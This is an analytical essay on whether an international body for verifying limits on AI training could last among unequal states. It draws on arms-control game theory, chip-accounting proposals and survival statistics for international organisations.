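# What would make an international body for verifying AI development last among unequal states

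## What an AI verification body would do, and what it means for one to last

An international verification body is a standing organisation, with its own staff, that gathers and judges evidence on whether several states are keeping a rule they have agreed on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical arms. Researchers and a growing number of governments now discuss a similar body for artificial intelligence, mostly because they fear that the most capable systems could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Its members would be unequal, since the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, while many other states have no advanced AI industry. Older bodies have had similarly unequal members, some for decades, and their record is the best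 available evidence on whether an AI body could last.

As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI development. In September, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could enable verification, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The United States and China were not among the first signatories. The two have so far agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

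### One rule, from declaration to response

Suppose states agree on a single rule, that nobody may train an AI model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Training is the stage at which a developer's computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it does its job well, and an operation is one basic calculation in that process. The figure comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to postpone AI smarter than humans until somebody knows how to build it safely. The draft also requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and leaves smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and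 they set the ceiling low for that reason. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the ceiling.

Such a rule is meant to hold back frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some writers use the term for any system able to do large-scale harm, even if many more capable ones exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verification to be much easier if only the most capable systems are of concern. This makes sense because there are always few systems at the frontier, while the number above a fixed level of danger grows as training gets cheaper. "Compute" can also mean two things, the computing operations or the chips that perform them. Inspectors cannot observe the operations from outside, but each chip is a physical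 object with an identifying number, and fewer than twenty factories make the advanced ones.

Each state first declares which data centres house its AI chips, how many chips each centre holds, and who owns them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state that has to show it complies the Prover, and whoever assesses its evidence the Verifier. In party-on-party inspection, treaty members inspect one another without international staff, so every state is both Prover and Verifier. A standing body takes over the role of Verifier. Its inspectors visit the declared centres, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and install cameras so that nobody can move the rest unseen after they leave.

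Inspectors need to know what the chips did as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, sometimes by running a job again, so that any dispute is about the time left unexplained. Inspectors would have to confirm nearly all of the log, as a rough calculation shows. A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half the nominal speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, would need some 556,000 hours to complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations. A centre with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so the run would take less than 8% of them, and inspectors who had confirmed 90% of the log could not rule it out. They would also have to add up the unexplained time across sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as the cautious case, that developers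 can spread one training run over distant sites with little loss, and two such centres with 5% of their hours unexplained would have enough between them. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen chips together outside a monitored facility, and sixteen chips would need about four years to complete the run.

All this concerns chips that a state has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into watching declared chips, tracking new ones from the factory and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. By a count they cite, public sources place only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at identified sites. The count covered only large facilities, so a determined search would find more. To find hidden chips, states would rely on national technical means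 (their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services) and on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one member requests because it suspects another.

The body then reports its finding, which will seldom settle whether a state broke the rules. If inspectors cannot account for 600,000 chip-hours, the cause may be a secret run or a lost log. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told senators weighing a missile treaty in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." Scher and Thiergart set a more practical standard. They say verification and enforcement should make a violation orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take a hundred times as long.

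Verification stops at the finding. What the members then do about it, whether they impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or shrug, is enforcement, and a body may be excellent at the first with no say over the second. A standard model from game theory shows how much each depends on the other. Let R be what a state gains per period while everyone keeps the limit, T what it gains while it cheats unnoticed, and P what it gains once the others have caught it and cooperation has ended, with T > R > P. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. If cheating takes k periods to come to light, keeping the rule pays as long as

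δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, a state that cheats ends up worse off than if it had complied, provided inspectors catch it within six periods. If the other members respond weakly, so that P is 2.5, inspectors must catch it within two. Better verification shortens k, the time to detection, and tougher enforcement lowers P, the cheater's payoff once caught. Harack and colleagues conclude from the same kind of reasoning that states need both. The model assumes that a cheater still has much to lose after it is caught. A state that expects one secret training run to put it permanently ahead would not expect that loss, so the prospect of being caught afterward would not deter it.

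States sometimes accept a rule without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues note that this is partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The terms reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) did not provide for inspectors either.

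### Existence, access and credibility

It is much harder to tell when a verification body has stopped working than when it has ceased to exist. A durable body continues to exist legally, keeps access to what it must check, and stays credible with its members. It can lose any one of these while keeping the others. Legal existence requires a treaty in force and funding for staff. Access requires that inspectors can reach the sites, records and people that the rule concerns. Credibility requires that even the members who dislike the findings believe they are honest and competent.

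A body that verifies a limit on AI training could keep operating after its members have stopped consulting it about whether the limit is holding. In the treaty's sixth year, for example, a large member might put its newest data centres on military bases and turn inspectors away, but stay in the treaty because leaving would look like an admission of guilt. The treaty would remain in force, and the body would still count chips in the older centres, publish its annual report, hold its conference and pay its staff. Members with good satellites would rely on them to check compliance, and the rest would have to guess.

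A verification body can also lose its credibility before it loses access. Its inspectors may be free to enter any building, yet half the member states may ignore their findings because a rival power trained most of the inspectors, or because they once cleared a site that later proved to be in breach.

An AI verification body could also fail without a hostile act by anyone. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with exactly 10²⁴ operations to become more capable, potentially much more, as algorithms and data improve. If members keep the treaty's threshold at that number, the body will still inspect everything it is entitled to inspect but will see less and less of what matters. If they lower it, inspectors will have to find smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance may fail below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Nuclear inspectors don't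 have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year. To stay as effective as it was at the start, an AI body would need members willing to keep renegotiating its access.

### Interests, trust and capacity

Why would unequal states keep such a body alive in all these respects? The likeliest conditions are shared interests, mutual trust and capacity.

Members' interests need not be identical, but each member has to prefer living under the rule, including its inspections, to its outside option, which is what it can expect if it leaves the agreement or never joins. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt could appeal to governments that worry about misuse, mass unemployment or a destabilised balance of power, even if they do not worry about runaway AI. They also admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Kyle Chan, a Brookings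 Institution fellow quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

People use the word "trust" for quite different beliefs. Trust in the other state is the belief that it intends to keep the rule. Verification exists because states rarely hold that belief about each other, and Scher and colleagues design their whole draft for parties who lack it.

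Trust in the inspectors is the belief that they are competent, impartial and not spying. The transparency-security trade-off makes this trust harder to establish, because an inspection that reveals enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can use. For example, confirming a training job by rerunning it requires access to the developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart think could become as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

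Trust in the evidence is the belief that a chip count or a camera feed is genuine. A state may accept the inspector and still suspect that whoever built the sealed monitoring device left a back door in it. A state without its own chip engineers cannot check this for itself.

So verification lets the parties place most of their trust in a staff and instruments that they can inspect, rather than in a rival's intentions, which nobody can inspect. They still need some trust in the other state because of the uncertainty that Shultz conceded.

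Capacity is the ability of a state, or of the body itself, to produce, obtain and judge technical evidence. A lack of capacity can undermine verification at the first step, because a government can declare only what it knows. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* describes how little the two leading powers know. No US federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. In China, some agencies lack the technical means, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Neither government seems ready to vouch that a declaration of its companies' training runs is complete.

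The older bodies offer a rough test of these conditions. If shared interests matter most, a body should lose access when an important member gains a better alternative to taking part, however good the body's instruments are. If trust in inspectors and evidence matters in its own right, a spying scandal or a mistaken finding should do lasting damage even when interests stay the same. If capacity matters, members who cannot judge the evidence should repeat the view of whichever power they depend on. The test is rough because the conditions rarely change one at a time. For example, rivals who come to share an interest often begin to trust each other's inspectors in the same years.

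### How the members would differ

Members can be unequal in power, in technical ability, in what they gain from the rule, or in what they must open to inspection. Two states can be equal in one of these ways and unequal in another.

Power is the ability to shape the rules and to survive breaking them. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement formalizes this power by making the United States and China the only initial members of its governing council. States can also gain power over AI through the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands influence over the industry that its own AI developers could not.

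A country can have technical ability without a large AI industry. American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one, according to the Stanford figures in Delo, but the US government's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. Britain may therefore be better able to judge a finding than its model output suggests.

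A state's gains from the rule depend on its position when the rule took effect. A leading power gives up some of its lead in return for protection from its rival's next model, while a state with no AI industry gives up nothing today and is protected from accidents in other countries' data centres. But the draft by Scher and colleagues preserves access to current AI applications while forbidding new training above the ceiling, so a latecomer could never lawfully train models like those the leaders had already trained. Governments outside the two leading powers have reason to watch for such terms, and the statement published by the President of Finland includes a call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

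Exposure to inspection is the most unequal of the four. A rule that opens every large AI data centre to inspection applies equally to all members, but in practice inspectors would repeatedly visit the same handful of countries. Those countries are also the best able to refuse, and they need the body's reports least because they have their own satellites and intelligence services. Most other members would have nothing to inspect and would vote on findings they could not check independently.

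## Why states accept inspection and why they stop

States with nothing to inspect would give up little by joining an AI verification body. Its survival would depend more on the few states that had to open their data centres, and on whether anyone was willing to pay for inspectors.

### Who notices cheating

Governments seldom pay for inspectors when someone else will report cheating for free. If a country breaks trade rules to keep out foreign steel, steelmakers abroad lose orders, know which government is responsible, and complain to their own. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) builds a theory of monitoring on cases like this. It distinguishes four arrangements, based on whether governments want to protect the victims of cheating and whether those victims can easily tell that someone has cheated and who it was.

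| | Victims can easily detect cheating | Victims cannot easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments protect the victims** | Victims detect it and their governments complain (trade) | A treaty organisation inspects (nuclear non-proliferation, the International Monetary Fund) |
| **Governments do not protect them, or only partly** | Victims and campaign groups report it (human rights) | Campaign groups do most of the monitoring (environment) |

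In arms control, the victims of a violation are other states, which want to protect themselves. But a hidden weapons programme has no visible effect until somebody tests the weapon. Two or three states might inspect one another, but Dai expects a shared inspectorate to become cheaper than mutual inspection as membership grows.

A limit on AI training resembles a nuclear treaty, because a secret training run harms nobody until someone uses the model. Other AI rules differ. For example, a ban on governments using AI to watch their own citizens would be closer to a human rights treaty, where the government that should report a breach is the one committing it. Dai warns against copying nuclear-style inspection into treaties whose members don't want the information, and this applies to any AI body asked to police every kind of AI rule at once.

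Even when governments want inspectors, each would rather have another government pay for them. Dai thinks a few states can solve this problem if they gain so much from monitoring that they would pay for all of it themselves. Those states would probably then have more say over the body than the rest. Relying on members' own reports is cheaper but often works less well. According to a US government survey that Dai cites, only 13 of 57 parties to seven environmental treaties filed any report in 1990.

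### How much a state can afford to show

A state that wants to inspect others may still refuse to be inspected. Any state can prove that it is keeping an arms limit by opening enough of its territory, so fear of cheating alone cannot explain why such limits are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off and use a two-state model to show how it prevents agreement.

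In their model one state might arm in secret. The other can offer it better terms in return for restraint, or take costly action such as going to war or arming in response. In slightly simplified notation, a deal deters secret arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

Here δ is the weight a state gives the next period, λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the new weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and c is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward a state could lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. More openness raises τ, so above some minimum level of openness, cheating is not worth the risk.

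States also limit how much inspection they will accept, because inspectors looking for banned weapons see other things, such as how a base is defended. Past some level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The inspected state knows this and refuses. If verifying compliance requires more openness than the inspected state will accept, no amount of inspection will produce an agreement.

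Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn nothing useful except whether the state was complying. With such perfect monitoring, each side could respond to the other's arming as well as it could without a deal, and both would save the expense of arming.

Between the world wars, the major naval powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit aircraft. The naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open dock, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories that made civil planes could soon make bombers. Allied supervision of Germany had shown that inspection could work there, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material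 were, and that France would then doubt its promise of protection. So a state may refuse inspection to hide weakness from an ally. An AI developer that has quietly fallen behind would have a similar motive.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the trade-off between verification and secrecy by giving up on "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities and settling on narrower access. At a production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Iraq had no such option in the 1990s. According to Coe and Vaynman, it obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes because it believed the inspectors could help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein.

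The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But a few enormous contests dominate that share of spending, so it doesn't show how many failed negotiations the trade-off explains. The authors also chose which cases to study. Still, they quote internal British and American records that show officials worrying about this trade-off, which is better evidence than the outcomes alone.

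Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the thing to be limited is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods, or kept close to other secrets. An AI data centre is large, but a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one, and the developer's code sits in the same building. Better technology will not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage along with monitoring, so that each gain in transparency may cost more security. <br>

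An outside monitor might avoid the problem altogether if it reported only whether a state had complied and kept everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman see this as the main attraction of a third party but also its weak point, because both sides must believe that the monitor will report any cheating it finds and that a rival's spies have not joined its staff. The spying that *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* warns about could happen inside an international body too.

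### Why weak states join bodies that strong states steer

In that model, states can hurt each other, but most members of an AI body could not hurt the leaders. Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that states can create an institution without every member gaining, contrary to what scholars often assume. His examples are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Some founders have what he calls "go-it-alone power", which means they would benefit from the arrangement even if the others stayed out. Once they go ahead, the others can no longer choose to keep things as they were.

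Suppose a country gains 5 units a year from AI today. The large powers then found a verification body and sell advanced chips only to its members, which reduces an outsider's gain to 3. Membership on the founders' terms is worth 4, so the country joins, although it would have preferred that the body never existed. It will leave if another supplier offers it chips and its gain from staying outside returns to 5. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's insight into why states join but disputes his explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions.

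Go-it-alone power is limited here because neither the United States nor China would gain much from restraining itself while the other raced ahead. Neither could therefore present the other with a finished body and wait for it to join. Together, they could present one to nearly every other state, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once pressed other states to forgo nuclear weapons.

Randall Stone, a political scientist, offers a less coercive explanation in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), which draws heavily on the International Monetary Fund. Weak states get formal rules and votes that count in ordinary times, but the leading state keeps informal ways to override both when its important interests are at stake. Weak states accept this because the institution would be worth little to them if the leading state left, and the leading state has to refrain from overriding most of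 the time or lose their consent.

A verification body could tolerate less interference from powerful members than an international lender can. A lender's other loans are still worth having if a powerful member occasionally gets easier terms for a friend, but if that member occasionally got a verification finding softened, other members would have to wonder whether any given finding had been softened too.

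### A worked example

A simple repeated game with invented numbers can show how the gains from a rule, the burden of inspection and the outside option interact. Each year a state gains b if everyone complies, and loses k through the secrets exposed and the disruption caused by inspection. (In the earlier model, k stood for the time to detection.) Without an agreement, the state gets n a year, its outside option. While it cheats undetected, it gets t instead of b, and inspectors catch it with probability p each year. Once they do, the agreement ends and the state gets n a year forever. The state gives next year a weight of δ relative to this year.

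A state that means to comply joins only if b − k ≥ n. Once inside, it complies only if

(b − k)/(1 − δ) ≥ [t − k + δpn/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)].

The left side is the value of complying forever, and the right side is the value of cheating until caught. Multiplying out gives a form that is easier to read:

t − b ≤ p × δ(b − k − n)/(1 − δ).

The left side is now the extra gain from one year of cheating, and the right side is the chance of being caught multiplied by everything the state would then lose.

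Inspectors who catch more cheating usually see more secrets, so k should rise with p. If k = 9p, with b = 10, n = 5, t = 16 and δ = 0.9, the condition becomes 6 ≤ 9p(5 − 9p), which holds only for p between about 0.22 and 0.33. Below that range, cheaters are too likely to escape detection, and above it, inspectors see so many secrets that members have too little to lose if they are caught. At p = 0.4, complying is worth 6.4 a year, which is more than the 5 available outside but less than the value of cheating. Inspectors who catch 40% of cheaters each year would therefore deter this state less well than inspectors who catch 30%.

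| State | b | n | k | Extra gain from a year's cheating | Largest expected loss, at the best p | Complies when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 9p | 6 | 6.25 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Inspection exposes slightly more | 10 | 5 | 10p | 6 | 5.63 | never |
| Leader that does well alone | 10 | 9 | 9p | 6 | 0.25 | never |
| Same leader, gaining more from the rule | 14 | 9 | 9p | 2 | 6.25 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

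In the starting case, a rise of one-ninth in the cost of inspection is enough to end compliance. If an instrument like the missile sensor instead cut k to 5p, the state would comply for any p from about 0.16 to 0.84.

When the cost of inspection, k, is 9p, no value of p makes the leader that does well alone comply, because it loses almost nothing when the agreement ends. Even inspectors certain to catch it within a year would deter it only if k were no more than about 0.33. With k at 9p, it complies for some values of p once its gain from the rule rises to 14, perhaps because it fears an accident or its rival's next model more than before. But this assumes that the gain from cheating, t, stays at 16. If whatever made the rule more valuable also raised t to 20, the range of p would shrink back to between 0.22 and 0.33.

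The game also suggests how membership goes wrong over time. In the starting case, where p = 0.3, a state whose outside option slowly improves stops complying when n passes about 5.1, though honest membership remains better than leaving until n reaches 7.3. A member whose alternatives are improving may therefore cheat long before it leaves, while the body keeps a full list of members.

The result depends on a severe punishment, ending the agreement for good. If the others instead readmitted a cheater after a fixed time, they would have to exclude it for at least 31 years to deter cheating in the starting case. Governments would struggle to make that threat believable.

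### What the game leaves out

Inspectors in this game never accuse an honest state. If they did so by mistake one year in a hundred, and the mistake ended the agreement, no value of p would produce compliance in the starting case. The leader with b = 14 has more to lose and would still comply for some values of p even with a false alarm one year in ten. Coe and Vaynman also leave false alarms out of their model. They expect that a modest rate would not change their main results, but acknowledge that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises.

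Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, argue that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. If that holds for inspection, a body that shows its evidence to all members has an advantage over rival intelligence services, because an accused state can at least see the evidence it has to answer.

The cheater in the game keeps nothing once inspectors catch it, but a state that secretly trained an AI model could stay ahead permanently, even after being caught. In Coe and Vaynman's model, successful cheating does permanently improve the cheater's bargaining position. A permanent advantage makes cheating harder to deter and makes early detection far more valuable than certain detection later.

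Coe and Vaynman's game treats each state as a single decision-maker. Earlier scholars of arms control saw domestic politics as the greatest obstacle to agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off is severe, which leaves each side unable to offer inspections strict enough to satisfy the other's hawks. Their account of the 1980s missile talks suggests this goes too far. Soviet leaders concluded that their military had resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Its secrets mattered to its standing at home but had little effect on the balance of power. A company that lobbies against inspection of its data centres might have similarly self-interested reasons.

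Finally, k depends on how inspectors behave. If they leak a trade secret or pass notes to their home government, they raise the burden of every later visit, and in the starting case that small increase would end compliance.

### Whether trust must come first

Coe and Vaynman argue that with enough monitoring, states do not need to trust each other, because any cheating would be detected at once and neither side's secret intentions would matter. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, thinks that cooperation requires some trust. An E-International Relations essay quotes his definition of trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation". The essay contrasts this with the view of Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, that leaders will protect their states' interests at any cost and that negotiators should look for a deal that serves both sides' interests.

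These positions are closer than they look, because inspection can reduce the trust a state needs without removing the need for it. Suppose cooperation brings a state 10 if its rival reciprocates and 0 if the rival exploits it, while staying out brings 5. The state should cooperate only if it believes the chance of reciprocation is at least one-half. Suppose inspection then lowers both payoffs from cooperation by 1 but catches exploitation early enough to save 4. The payoffs become 9 and 3, and the state needs to believe only that the chance is at least one-third. A state that puts the chance at one in ten would still refuse.

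Those rivals would need some other way to raise their trust. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate. A costly signal is a step that a state planning to exploit the other would not find worth taking. Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral concessions in the late 1980s persuaded many Western sceptics in this way. Letting inspectors in before any treaty requires it could also work as a signal, and so build trust.

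*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports a laboratory test of Kydd's model, with strong support for the predicted direction of the signals' effects. But players in a laboratory don't risk their country's security, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large a concession one government would need to make to another.

Powers (2025) defines trust differently, as a shortcut in a repeated game. A player checks its partner's actions until it has seen enough cooperation, then stops checking. Trust in this sense can only develop through verification, but it also reduces the demand for further checks. If an AI verification body found no violations for ten years, its members might cut its budget just as cheaper training was making secret runs easier to hide.

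## What the survival record of international organisations shows

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 international organisations that states had created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed by 2015. Earlier scholars had mostly assumed that such organisations rarely end, partly because they studied famous survivors such as NATO.

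She counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. She left out two-country bodies and any that another organisation had set up. These rules exclude some of the inspectorates most relevant to AI, such as the one Brazil and Argentina share and the UN Security Council's inspectors in Iraq. The organisations she counted are a mixture of postal unions, coffee boards, river commissions, alliances and trade blocs, and very few of them inspect anyone. Their history is therefore better evidence on whether an AI body would survive than on whether it would keep its access or credibility.

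Member states replaced 61 of the defunct organisations with a successor, dissolved 58, merged 40 into other organisations and let 48 lapse through at least ten years of inactivity. Only four ended because their treaties expired.

### Why young organisations are most at risk

International organisations that have died lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them died within twenty years of their founding. These figures leave out every organisation still alive, so they understate how long a new one can expect to last. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, accounted for the survivors in a sample of 150 organisations and put median survival at about 65 years. They also found that the risk of failure is high in the first two or three decades and later levels off, a pattern researchers call infant mortality.

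International organisations are especially likely to die young in periods of war and depression, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What kills international organisations?* (2020). Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organisations less than ten years old died, while the rate for organisations of all ages was 27% per decade. In the calmer years from 1950 to 1955, only 11% of the young ones died. She argues that a new organisation has little expertise to lose, and that governments have not yet built their own offices and routines around it. An AI body founded in the next few years would probably spend its early years amid rivalry between its two most important members.

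The average risk may fall with age because frail organisations die first, rather than because the survivors grow stronger. Suppose half of all new organisations are frail, with a 10% chance of dying each year, and half are sturdy, with a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After twenty years most of the frail ones have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is 2.2%, although no organisation has become any safer. If this explains the real pattern, an AI body with a bad founding bargain would not become safer by surviving its first decades. The First World War also fits poorly with the idea that age protects organisations, since those that died were on average 22 years old when it began and those that survived were 23.

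### Members, staff and mandate

To separate one influence from another, the studies of organisational death use a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the risk that an organisation which has lasted to age t will end at that age. The model writes it as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk at that age, each x is a feature such as the number of members, and each β is the coefficient the researchers estimate for it. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the hazard ratio, the number by which one more unit of the feature multiplies the risk. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's coefficient for membership is −0.032, and e to that power is about 0.97, so each additional member goes with a risk about 3% lower. Ten additional members go with a risk 27% lower.

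She ran the model twice, first counting every ending as a death, then counting only outright endings, in which no successor or merger partner took over the work. The table shows her coefficients as hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from her standard errors. A range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Comparison | Any ending | Outright endings only |
|---|---|---|
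| Ten more members | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.80) | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.75) |
| Security body rather than economic | 1.30 (0.79 to 2.12) | 1.79 (1.02 to 3.14) |
| Technical body rather than economic | 0.60 (0.38 to 0.96) | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.90) |
| European members rather than global | 7.2 (2.3 to 22) | 2.3 (0.8 to 6.7) |

When only outright endings count, the coefficient is 0.581 for security bodies and −0.754 for technical ones, relative to economic bodies. A security body therefore has about 3.8 times the risk of ending that a technical one has. The range for the risk ratio between security and economic bodies only just excludes 1, which would mean equal risk, so the true difference between them could be very small.

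An AI verification body would be both a technical and a security organisation. Its staff would do technical work, such as counting chips and rerunning training jobs, but its members would have founded it because they feared one another's weapons or accidents. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni classes disarmament organisations as security bodies, and her explanation of why technical organisations last suggests that an AI body should be classed the same way. Technical organisations tend to handle matters such as postal rates or weights and measures, where every country gains from a common standard, few politicians care about the details, and abandoning a standard after adopting it is expensive. These reasons don't apply to a limit that the most powerful members would gain from breaking.

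An AI body could also be vulnerable to technological change, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni expects to threaten technical organisations more than shifts in power do. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, for example, which dealt with computing, had a large staff but closed when its field changed quickly and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, competed with it.

The apparent protection from a large membership is less certain than its narrow range suggests. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used each organisation's last recorded membership, and she warns that successful organisations attract members while failing ones lose them. Fourteen organisations that lived through the First World War still exist, and their average membership grew from 18 in 1914 to 125 in 2015. An organisation that died in 1920 had no time to grow like that. Membership in 1914 is fairer evidence because it predates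 the war. The 31 organisations that survived the war had 14 members on average in 1914, and the 16 that died had 7. But 9 of those 16 were European organisations in the middle of the fighting, so their location may have mattered more than their size.

Debre and Dijkstra measured membership size year by year and found no clear link between it and an organisation's death. Their sample is smaller, so they could have missed a modest effect. It would still be unwise to assume that recruiting a hundred states would be enough for an AI body to survive.

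It is also unclear whether a body open to all states lasts longer than one with restricted membership. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's direct comparison, open organisations last longer. But when she controls for region and size, the coefficients for restricted membership are strongly negative, which would mean that restricted organisations last longer. Most open organisations are also global, so there are few cases for separating the effect of openness from that of global reach.

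Staff size has the largest effect in Debre and Dijkstra's study of 150 international organisations. They drew a random sample from a list of 534, balanced by region and field, and added a few prominent organisations such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 36 of the 150 had died, successors had replaced 16, and other organisations had absorbed 9. In the model for 1945 to 2014, having more than fifty staff has a hazard ratio of about 0.11 (coefficient −2.220). If an organisation with a smaller staff had a 40% chance of dying within fifty years, an otherwise similar one with more than fifty staff would have a chance of about 5%. The effect is weaker over the longer period from 1815, with a hazard ratio of 0.23.

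They suggest several reasons. Experienced officials can broker compromises between members, find new work when the old work ends, and look for other donors when one stops paying. For example, when the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's staff persuaded other governments to pledge more. States may also hesitate to abandon an institution in which they have invested heavily.

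That last reason could account for much of the result, since states tend to give large staffs to organisations they already mean to keep. Missing data could also exaggerate the result. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that failed. They coded an organisation as small when descriptions of it contained no sign of a sizeable staff. If some of the failed organisations were in fact larger, having a large staff protects an organisation less than the data suggest. However, only four organisations with large staffs failed in the sample, and three of them (the League of Nations, the Allied commission in the Rhineland and the Soviet bloc's economic council) did so after upheavals on the scale of a world war or the end of the Cold War.

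Almost any serious AI inspectorate would need more than fifty people, so the finding does little to help its founders choose between designs. It does suggest that it is risky to start with a tiny secretariat and hope that members will pay for inspectors later.

Debre and Dijkstra found that flexible founding treaties had no clear effect on whether international organisations died or were replaced, though flexibility might seem especially valuable for AI, where a fixed limit on training would soon become outdated. They checked whether each treaty let members withdraw, allowed amendments or an expiry date, and left its mandate loosely worded. Majority voting did have a clear effect. They estimate that organisations using it were more likely to die at first, but less likely after roughly twelve or thirteen years, and suggest that this is because stable voting coalitions take time to form.

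These measures record only whether a treaty contains a clause. They do not show whether members could agree to use it.

### When members disagree or leave

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that a varied membership spreads risk. A regional economic crisis may end a regional trade agreement, but a global trade organisation still has members elsewhere who need it. This works when trouble reaches different members at different times. In an AI body, a confrontation between the United States and China would involve the two members whose restraint made the agreement worthwhile for everyone else, so having a hundred other members on six continents would not spread that risk. Her data on regions and numbers measure how varied the members are, but not whether their interests conflict.

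Debre and Dijkstra come closer to measuring conflict. They used votes in the UN General Assembly to place each state on a scale, then calculated how widely an organisation's members were spread along it. A wider spread predicted replacement, with a coefficient of 1.773, but not death. An increase of half a point in the spread multiplies the risk of replacement by about 2.4. They suggest that members who cannot agree inside an old organisation may start a new one. The estimate rests on 16 replacements, and UN votes are a rough guide to whether two states would let each other's experts into a data centre.

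Replacement can be an improvement, as it arguably was when the World Trade Organization took over from a looser trade agreement in 1995. But the successor to an inspection body has to win its rights of entry again, and a member that regretted the original terms could use the chance to weaken them. Highly institutionalised organisations, such as those with the power to settle disputes or enforce decisions, were much less likely to be replaced, with a hazard ratio of about 0.19.

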